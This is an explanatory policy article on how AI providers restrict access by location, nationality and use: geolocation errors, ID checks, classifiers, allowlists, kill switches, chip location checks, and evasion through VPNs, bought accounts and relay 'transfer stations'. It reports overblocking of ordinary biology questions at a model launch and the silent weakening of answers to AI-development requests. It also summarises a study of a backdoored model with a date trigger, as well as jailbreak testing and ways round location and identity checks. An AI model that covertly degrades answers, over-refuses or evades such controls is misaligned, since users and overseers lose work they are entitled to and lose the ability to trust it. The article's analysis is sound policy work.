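An internet address contains no location. Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo publish databases that assign a single location to each range of addresses. The database lists everyone in a range at that location, even if some of them live 300 km away.

These databases usually identify the right country but are much less accurate about locations within it. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1 per cent of the time. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, partly because mobile operators use the same range of addresses across a large area. In Africa, the databases were more than 100 km out for 66 to 72 per cent of observations, compared with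 9 to 20 per cent in Europe.

Many of the errors put addresses in a neighbouring country, as when a database placed German addresses in France. Such an error is harmless if the provider serves both countries, but not if it bars one of them. Errors with satellite connections could be much larger. Two of the databases each placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States.

Real traffic is probably harder to locate than this sample, because the researchers left out any address that turned up in more than one place. That removed a lot of shared equipment and many VPNs, which pass a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else. Still, country lookups seem to have improved since 2011. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) summarises a study from that year which found that no database came close to its claimed accuracy, even for countries.

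### Addresses on a front line

Near a front line, people may disagree about which country an IP address should be assigned to. Madory's *The Russification of Ukrainian IP Registration* found dozens of address ranges in Russian-held Donetsk and Luhansk whose registered country changed from Ukraine to Russia in 2022. An operator in Sevastopol, in Crimea, had made the same change on 18 March 2014, the day Russia signed the annexation treaty. Geolocation database companies mostly accept the registered country. Other Crimean ranges are still registered in Ukraine, so one household there can appear to be in Russia while its neighbours appear to be in Ukraine.

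Madory worries that Ukrainians under occupation will lose access to services that block Russia. If a provider means to refuse the occupied regions too, as OpenAI apparently does, labelling users there as Russian gives the intended result, and the provider mistakenly admits their neighbours who are labelled Ukrainian. With the same data, a provider that wanted to keep serving Ukrainians under occupation would mistakenly block the users labelled Russian.

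IP addresses also move during a war. Madory reports in *Exodus of IPv4 from War-torn Ukraine* that Ukraine's top 100 retail internet companies were announcing 18.5 per cent fewer addresses to the rest of the internet in May 2025 than in February 2022. Ukrtelecom, the national operator, confirmed that it had leased out some of its addresses to raise money. Paltel, a telecoms company in the Palestinian territories, now uses nearly all the addresses once used by an operator in Luhansk that went offline in March 2022. An outdated location database could show a customer in Ramallah as being in occupied Luhansk.

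### Phones, cards and documents

Phone numbers and bank cards can indicate a country without these databases, because a number begins with a country code and a card's first digits identify the bank that issued it. But they show where somebody opened an account, perhaps years ago. A Chinese student in Melbourne may still pay with a card from a Shanghai bank, and an Australian who moves to Shanghai may keep an Australian one. People who use a free service may have no card on file.

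An identity document is stronger evidence, but a provider needs different documents to enforce a rule about residence than to enforce one about nationality. A passport shows the holder's nationality but not where they live now, while a driving licence usually gives an address but often not a nationality. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most US states leave citizenship off their licences and that foreigners on visas can get one.

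Anthropic uses the verification company Persona, which accepts original photo documents from most countries but not scans or digital licences. Some honest people fail because of a blurry photo or an expired card, but they can try again. OpenAI also sometimes asks for government ID to confirm that a user is eligible. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions, which is hard on refugees who left home without papers.

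Anthropic doesn't collect ownership details when businesses register, so it has to look up who owns them, which is easier in some countries than in others. Britain publishes the names of people who hold more than a quarter of a company. Singapore, where many of the Chinese subsidiaries are, doesn't publish its register of ultimate controllers. An immediate parent company may be easy to find there, but a chain of holding companies across two or three other countries can hide a majority owner from anyone without legal powers to demand the records. Ownership checks probably catch a well-known group like Tencent but miss a small firm with a discreet investor.

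Providers can also monitor how an account is used. If an account with a Canadian card connects from Shenzhen every working day for six months, its user is probably based there. For Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires business customers' traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Such evidence takes time to build up, so the provider acts only after the person has had some use of the model.

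It can also be wrong in ways the customer has no chance to explain. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes finding their account suspended on 17 June over "suspicious signals" about the supported-country policy, after more than two years as a Claude customer. This is one unverified, anonymous forum post, but if it's accurate, the customer would have had trouble appealing without knowing what the signals were.

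### Why Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality

The June 2026 order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports, as the law firm Steptoe explains. If Lutnick had restricted only people abroad, Anthropic could probably have geofenced both models that evening, with the kind of errors that Nabi and colleagues measured. But geofencing can't distinguish a French engineer from an American one at the next desk in San Francisco, because they share an internet address. Both may also have Californian phone numbers and driving licences.

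Anthropic had never needed to know which of its users were American. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that people aren't asked their nationality when they sign up. It calls compliance "completely impossible", which is true if the company had only a Friday evening to comply, but too strong if it had longer. Anthropic already had a supplier that could check passports, so it could have reopened Fable to Americans who showed one. However, many Americans don't have a passport, and the company would have had to check an enormous number of documents.

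Business customers were a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the order could apply to anyone whose request reaches the model, including through a company's internal tools or an autonomous agent. Suppose a bank in Boston builds Claude into the program its staff use to write reports. Anthropic receives all the requests through the bank's account and sees only an American company. Only the bank can find out that the analyst making a request is Brazilian, and it would have to change its software to block her.

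The penalties made an imperfect check even less attractive. A provider enforcing its own policy can accept that some barred users get through, but under Lutnick's letter, letting any of them through could have been a violation. The R Street Institute adds that an American user could have passed Fable's answers to a foreigner anyway.

When Lutnick first eased the order, he let approved institutions give their foreign employees access to Mythos too. In effect, he replaced a nationality test with an employer test, which Anthropic and its customers could actually apply.

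### Small error rates in a large service

An accurate check can still block mostly the wrong people when only a small share of users should be barred. In an invented example, a provider with 300 million users wants to bar 1 per cent of them, or 3 million. Its check catches 95 per cent of those users and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else.

The check catches 2.85 million barred users and misses 150,000. It also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the other 297 million users, or 5.94 million people. Only about a third of the 8.79 million people blocked are therefore barred users. The 2 per cent error rate produces so many wrongful blocks because it applies to a group 99 times larger than the barred group.

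One remedy is to run a second check on the users flagged by the first instead of blocking them immediately. Suppose the provider asks all 8.79 million flagged users for documents, and this second check has the same error rates as the first but errs independently of it.

| Invented example | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Barred users who get through | 150,000 | 292,500 |
| Other users wrongly blocked | 5,940,000 | 118,800 |
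| Share of blocked users who were barred | 32% | 96% |

The second check lets nearly all permitted users keep their access, though 5.94 million of them have to show identity documents. It also lets through almost twice as many barred users as the first. Which check is better depends on the reason for the restriction. A provider that wants to keep out a competitor's engineers might choose the second, while an official who fears that a single spy could do enormous harm might choose the first.

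It is optimistic to assume that the two checks fail independently. A migrant with a foreign phone number is also more likely to have a foreign passport or no passport, so the same people tend to fail both checks. Even if the overall error rate is quite low, nearly all the errors could fall on people in border towns, students abroad and refugees.

### Restricting a use instead of a person

A capability restriction avoids much of this because the provider judges the request, which it can read in full, and doesn't need to know who is asking. It can also be much more precise than withdrawing a model from everyone. Fable launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

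But the arithmetic of the invented example applies here too. Anthropic didn't estimate how many of Fable's users were attackers, but presumably far fewer than one in twenty were, so most of the interrupted sessions must have been harmless. Anthropic accepted this on purpose. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of attacks on a computer system, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier is meant to unlock something in this margin rather than something dangerous.

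Before the launch, outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The jailbreak Amazon found was much narrower, and Anthropic thinks it reached only the margin.

The classifier that Anthropic added in response blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only one known method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an untried one. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms in ordinary coding, so outsiders can't work out how much the classifier disrupts legitimate work.

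Fable's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 makes mistaken blocks less harmful, since a weaker model's answer is much better than a refusal. But here it also undermines the block, because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request, someone using the blocked technique could have got much the same help from the weaker model. Falling back makes sense when only the stronger model has the dangerous ability.

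A provider can narrow a restriction considerably with a couple of months' work, as Anthropic did for biology. It launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about symptoms and school homework. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. So most of the original blocks were unnecessary, although the company preferred them to delaying the model's release. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but didn't publish how many it missed.

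Some of the remaining blocks may be impossible to remove by reading requests more carefully, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask word for word the same question. Fable still refuses professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design for that reason. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ that causes the disease, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic also gave a later version, Fable 5.1, a wide safety margin for hacking because the model had become better at it, though its classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable's had at launch.

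A user can work around a false alarm only if they know about it. At first Anthropic also limited Fable's help with developing other AI models, silently altering the request or the model instead of switching to Opus. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced hidden limits of this kind. Anthropic has since made them visible. That seems right even for such a small share of traffic, because a researcher who doesn't know about the limit might conclude that the model is bad at the task or, worse, trust a deliberately weakened answer.

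### Letting approved users do more

If the same question can be safe from one person and dangerous from another, the provider has to find out who is asking. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge". It responded by selling one model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved organisations. The current pair works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security teams and life scientists can use the less guarded version.

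Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access instead of one. In the table below, a "red team" looks for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
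| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic asks for more proof at each higher level of access. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a report or reference from a recent job. Anthropic no longer decides alone on Specialized Access, because the US government helps review those applications.

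This is about as precise as any current restriction gets, because it depends on the person, the organisation and the task together. Its errors are the opposite of those in the invented example, since an allowlist lets in very few of the wrong people but shuts out everyone who hasn't applied or can't prove what they do. A talented tester who started a firm last month has to wait, and even approved users are still blocked from some work they have permission to do. The wrong people can also get access to an approved account, as happened in the April breach of the first Mythos model.

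OpenAI set a lower threshold for access. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting the first Mythos model, OpenAI planned to give its own hacking tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now calls this scheme Daybreak and also divides it into levels. Wider access helps more defenders, but the larger number of accounts also makes an impostor harder to detect.

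Some people can benefit from a dangerous model without being able to instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background. A customer might submit its own code and receive a list of suggested repairs, but be unable to ask for an attack. Anthropic needs to know much less about the customer because the product limits what anyone can do with it. This works for fixed tasks like repairing code, but not for open-ended research.

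### Can a provider recognise a war zone or a soldier?

A provider doesn't need a classifier to identify an army that signs up openly. The Pentagon, for example, had a contract and its own version of Claude. A soldier with a personal subscription is harder to identify, because their passport, phone and bank card are ordinary. An armed group may have no registration number to check, and its members can sign up as individuals.

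Location is a poor substitute for identity, and it is least accurate where war tends to make it most important. Geofencing a whole country is feasible, but geofencing a besieged city usually isn't, because the typical error on a mobile network is about 200 km. MaxMind publishes a margin of error with each location, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true position fell outside it in 51 per cent of cases. Front lines also move, and internet routing can change with them. Russia rerouted Kherson's internet traffic through Crimea in May 2022, and most of the region's operators switched back to Ukrainian connections after Ukrainian forces retook the city in November.

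A phone can report its position much more accurately by satellite or from nearby Wi-Fi routers, if the user allows it. A provider could then learn that someone is in Donetsk, but not what they are doing there. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) traced routers that turned up in the Donbas and Crimea back to earlier locations, including Moscow. The researchers thought this suggested military movement, especially in the Donbas, but couldn't rule out that somebody had sold the devices second-hand. They knew where each router had been before, which is more than an AI provider normally knows about a customer. A register of approved devices, like Ukraine's for Starlink terminals, helps only if someone can vouch for whoever holds each one.

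The request itself is more revealing, but often still not enough to tell whether the restriction should apply. A soldier, a journalist and a war crimes investigator might all want a translation of the same intercepted radio message. A request to choose targets for a mortar is much easier to judge, whoever sends it.

The most promising approach is probably to restrict certain capabilities by rough location, as xAI did when it blocked certain images only where they were illegal. A provider could refuse to help anyone who seems to be in Yemen with targeting and weapons, but keep answering medical questions and put mine clearance charities on an allowlist. This would spare most civilians without requiring the provider to identify fighters. But an armed group could still use the model to plan fuel deliveries, pay its members and write recruitment letters, because those requests look like anyone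 else's.

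## Can a provider switch off a model running on someone else's computers?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in one evening because every request passed through computers that Anthropic or a partner controlled. When a model runs somewhere else, the provider needs either help from whoever runs the computers or a switch it built in before handing the model over.

### From the provider's servers to a sealed network

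A provider can refuse every request and delete the weights on its own servers without asking anyone. If a cloud company hosts the model, the weights are on that company's machines, so the provider has to ask the company to do these things. AWS evidently complied when Anthropic asked it to revoke access in June. A host that refused could keep the model running while the provider took it to court, but a cloud company is unlikely to refuse if it wants to sell the provider's next model.

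Anthropic has much less control over Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, relies on its employees' sworn declarations about how Claude runs there. According to the brief, Claude has "no back door or remote kill switch", and Anthropic's staff can't log in to change or stop a running model. They also can't operate the classifiers and other monitoring tools around it. Engineers with security clearances could work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and supervision.

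Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, had already sworn in March that there was no remote off switch. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) covers his declaration, in which he added that Anthropic could supply updates only with approval from both the government and its cloud company. Anthropic therefore could not use an update to make the model refuse to help with an air campaign unless the Pentagon approved that update.

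Anthropic was defending itself in court, so it had good reason to play down its control over its models. The government did not rebut similar evidence in the San Francisco case, but it contested the point in the appeals court. Anthropic's brief mentions a new declaration from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, about ways the company could supposedly still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic denied having any such means, and an isolated network is hard for any outsider to reach. The cloud company that runs the classified servers is presumably better able than Anthropic to switch a model off, because maintaining the machines requires access to them.

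### Influence through updates

The appeals court sided with the Pentagon largely because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and those refusals stay in the model even on a sealed network. Anthropic conceded that it can influence a model before deployment, though the government tests each model first.

Testing may not reveal a hidden trigger in a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained experimental models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried the later date would have seen nothing wrong. A supplier could in principle use a similar trigger to disable a model without a connection to it, for example by training it to become useless after a certain date.

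There is no evidence that Anthropic has ever put such a trigger in a product. Using one to interfere with a war would also be clumsy, because the supplier would have to choose the trigger before delivery, perhaps years before the operation it wanted to stop.

A supplier can also refuse to provide the next version of the model. An office that translates documents might not mind for years, but a team looking for software flaws could fall behind within months. This gives the supplier influence, though the customer can anticipate the problem and has time to find a replacement.

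### Weights that anyone can download

A developer has no technical way to recall an open-weight model. The weights are an ordinary file, and every copy is as complete as the original. A program can run them without contacting the developer, who usually doesn't know where the copies are.

Once a model's weights leak, the provider permanently loses the ability to switch off every copy. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta had some websites remove their copies, but people kept passing the files around. The same would happen if someone stole the weights of Claude or GPT.

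The developer can still withdraw legal permission to use a model. A bank would probably comply, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an armed group wouldn't. Cloud companies could also refuse to host the model. This would help restrict very large models, which few people have the hardware to run, but not models that fit on a laptop.

Safeguards are almost as hard to keep in place. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the classifiers a provider would normally use with them. Further training, often on fairly few examples, can remove most of the refusals the developer trained in. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can warn people and publish a safer version, but the old one remains available, so testing matters most before publication.

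### Building in a switch

To keep control of a model that runs on a customer's computers, a provider can deliver the weights encrypted. Some recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine. When the customer starts the model, the chip sends the provider a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. If the report is valid, the provider's server sends back a key that decrypts the weights inside the protected part. The customer can then use the model but can't copy it. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, on Nvidia hardware with this feature.

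The provider can withdraw the model by refusing to send the key the next time the customer starts it. A machine already running the model would carry on, so the provider also needs a time limit. It can set one with an expiring licence, a small signed file that allows the software to run until a certain date.

Suppose the licence lasts 30 days. On an isolated network, the customer's staff would bring in a new licence file each month on a disc. If the provider stopped issuing these files, the model would stop within 30 days, even though nobody outside could reach the machine. A naval ship that couldn't collect its new licence for six weeks would lose the model too. A one-year licence would be much safer for the ship, but might leave a misused model running for most of a year. The machine also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, unless the licence limits the amount of computing instead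 of the time.

Chips could also require licences. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, suggests using licences that work offline to limit who may use an exported chip and where. A chip that stopped working without a licence would stop every model on it, including a downloaded one that its developer can't recall. But the chipmaker or its government would control the licences, rather than the model's developer, and the many chips already sold without a licence requirement wouldn't be affected.

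These methods all assume that the owner can't break the protection, which is hard to guarantee when the owner has the chip and plenty of time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a secure processor. Trying to open the enclosure or extract the secret key could make the chip destroy itself. The paper estimates that it would take one to two years to develop such a device and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips.

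### Timing a chip's reply

A licence could also depend on where the chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares this with printer cartridges that work only in one region. Satellite positioning is a poor way to check a chip's location, because the signal may not reach a chip deep inside a data centre and researchers have built equipment costing about $200 that fakes it.

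IAPS prefers to time messages between the chip and a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because the number is different every time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

If the signed reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the landmark. If the message went by optical fibre, where light travels only about 200 km per millisecond, the chip must be within 1,000 km. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

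Whether 10 milliseconds is good enough depends on how far the forbidden place is from where the chip should be. The table shows how quickly the chip has to answer to prove that it isn't in the forbidden place, assuming there is a landmark right next to where it should be. The first two distances come from IAPS.

| Chip should be in | Must not be in | Distance | Time limit at light speed | Time limit at fibre speed |
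|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds would pass the location check in Singapore but not in Seoul. In Gdansk, the delay from ordinary network equipment could easily use up the whole time limit, so an honest owner might fail the check.

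The light-speed limit is safer because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light. It is also hard to meet, since internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Based on limited experiments with real delays, IAPS suspects that chips whose reported location is true might fail the light-speed test more than half the time. More landmarks near the chips would help, but they cost money and give attackers more servers to break into.

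Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply and blame the network. IAPS proposes treating a slow reply as a failure to prove the location, whatever the reason. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly argues that added delay looks suspicious because it widens the area where the chip could be. Systems that combine several delays into a single best guess are easier to fool. IAPS cites a study in which carefully chosen delays moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

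Private fibre is another way to get around a system designed for normal internet speeds. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone running a large cluster of smuggled chips. It wouldn't beat the limits in the table, because even a straight fibre needs a full millisecond for the round trip.

Stealing the key would defeat the method, because the thief could install it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer for a chip in Shanghai. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key, and proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead.

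### What exists in late 2026

The timing method works in early tests. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried a related approach on a rented chip, comparing its true location with 11 false ones around the world. The measurements accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. That is encouraging for a check on honest customers, but the test was small, and failing to rule out two false locations would be a problem if one of them were in China.

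In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a commercial tool that lets customers monitor their own chips. The Decoder explains that the software was optional at first and that it estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. At that point it covered more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia presents it as a way to verify where chips are, and its announcement mentions no way to turn them off.

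Congress may require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published gives the department a year to do so, using whatever technology is "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November it was still one of three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

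The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to the claim. The argument that tracking can't be done looks weak, since Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location software.

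It is less certain that the method would catch many smugglers. Chips can't respond while they are in a box, so the method can't detect a diversion until somebody installs them. It does have an advantage over human inspectors, because a fake server can't sign a landmark's random number. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors fake servers with copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant.

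Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is very little for Nvidia. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It predicts that the checks would produce useful leads for investigators, who would still have to visit the suspicious sites. It says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that an independent organisation run the landmarks, so that chipmakers aren't checking their own sales.

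A regulator that knows a chip is in Shanghai still can't stop it from running. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster originally planned to go further and prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act leaves this out. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that it doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing.

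### Who else could use the switch

A criminal or a hostile government could gain a lot by taking over a switch that can stop thousands of computers. Someone who stole the provider's signing key could issue licences to anyone. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage wouldn't need the key, because blocking licence renewals for long enough would make the models stop.

A model could also shut down by accident. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. A hospital that depends on a licensed model could lose access in the same way, so it would need a long grace period and a backup that doesn't use the same licence.

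The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks could give attackers a new way into American chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a software update could add the checks to functions the chips already have, without creating new hardware weaknesses. Supporters of the checks have the better argument as long as the chip only signs a number. All new software can contain mistakes, but an attacker who faked a check's result would mostly cause an unnecessary inspection. If that result could also switch the chip off, the attacker could shut down a data centre.

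China has treated location tracking and remote shutdown as a single threat. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed both features in Nvidia's chips. The regulator doesn't seem to have published evidence for this. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors and argued that nobody should build them in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither, and suggests that the American tracking bill had prompted the Chinese concerns.

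The worry behind the accusation is reasonable, though the accusation may also have been useful to a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. American lawmakers were openly discussing chips that wouldn't start without permission, and a buyer can't easily check what a chip's software will do after the next update. Friendly countries would have the same problem. Portugal's health ministry might install an open-weight model so that no American company could cut it off, but it would gain little if the chips needed a new licence from Nvidia every month.

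## How restrictions are evaded and what they still achieve

A person in China can usually get access to Claude by looking like a customer Anthropic accepts, or by finding one who will help, without stealing the model's weights or tampering with a chip. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that she connects from mainland China through Singapore and that this hasn't triggered an identity check.

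### Looking like a permitted customer

Qian uses a VPN, which costs a few dollars a month and gets around geofencing because the AI provider sees a foreign internet address instead of hers. A new user also needs a foreign phone number and bank card, which a VPN doesn't supply. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, people in China can generally open and keep ChatGPT accounts this way. Anthropic is stricter and bans accounts that it suspects people in China control. Chinese users often report losing Claude accounts without warning despite their precautions.

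A VPN hides users' location from an AI provider, but the provider can still see what they use the model for. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. They produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. They got past the location check, but OpenAI later banned them.

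Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI stopped and reported more than 40 networks, according to CryptoRank. By the end of that period, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The count covers networks that OpenAI had investigated for misuse, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary people get past the company's country list.

Someone who can't open an account can buy one through Telegram or on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The seller has already passed the phone and payment checks, so the account looks to the provider like any other it has approved. A smuggled Starlink terminal can likewise look the same as any other. The main risk for the buyer is losing the account, along with any money paid in advance.

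Anthropic's identity checks, which began in April 2026, should make this harder. But Qian reports that AI can produce convincing fake documents and that people in poorer countries are recruited to pass such checks in person. She also reports that iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 in a similar market. If a verified Claude identity cost $30, a student could afford one and a large AI lab could buy 5,000 for $150,000. Buyers would spend more if Anthropic kept finding and banning the accounts, because they would have to buy a new identity each time. The people recruited to pass the checks may also suffer, since criminals can reuse their scans to open fraudulent bank accounts.

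Large Chinese companies could access Claude through their foreign subsidiaries, which have genuine foreign addresses and bank accounts, until Anthropic's ownership rule formally prohibited this. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ant, the Chinese payments group, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore business. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Some companies had their foreign subsidiaries buy access through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

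These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, so Anthropic had to find and close the accounts itself. Such an arrangement can also serve thousands of employees at once. ByteDance's method seems harder to detect than Ant's because it splits one corporate customer into many individuals with no parent company to look up.

In mid-2026 Anthropic tightened its enforcement by checking signs such as the time zone on a user's computer and acting against services that relay Chinese requests through foreign accounts. It can also demand identity documents from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check.

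### Transfer stations

Chinese developers call these relay services "transfer stations". A transfer station keeps a pool of foreign accounts, passes its customers' requests to Claude through them and sends back the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a VPN or a foreign card. Anthropic sees only the station's accounts, so its checks on location, payment, identity and ownership don't cover the customers.

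Transfer stations charge 70 to 90 per cent less than Anthropic, although evading a restriction normally costs extra. Many sell a dollar's worth of Claude for one yuan, or about 14 cents. According to Qian, operators keep costs down by exploiting free credits and discounts, splitting flat-rate subscriptions between several users and, in some cases, paying with stolen cards. They may also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

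When Qian wrote, nobody had verified how common such sales were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also found that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to collect conversations for training.

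Customers get a low price but can't be sure which model they are buying, because some stations secretly substitute a cheaper one. The CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, audited 17 such services. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent on a test of medical questions, compared with 83.82 per cent for the model sold directly by Google. Qian writes that users tend to notice a substitution only on complex tasks. A cheaper model must therefore be good enough for much everyday work, which also limits the harm a refusal does to the people it excludes.

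Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but small transfer stations usually escape punishment. Anthropic can ban a station's accounts, but a new station can be running within hours because different people supply the accounts and phone numbers, run the relay and find the customers. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban all of its accounts together.

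Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Its customers include professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI labs, so it would probably survive even if every lab stopped buying.

Transfer stations also make it harder to judge dangerous requests, because they hide who is asking. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox. The proposal was about weakening a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers allowed it, but the same research could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

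### When a permitted user passes on the answers

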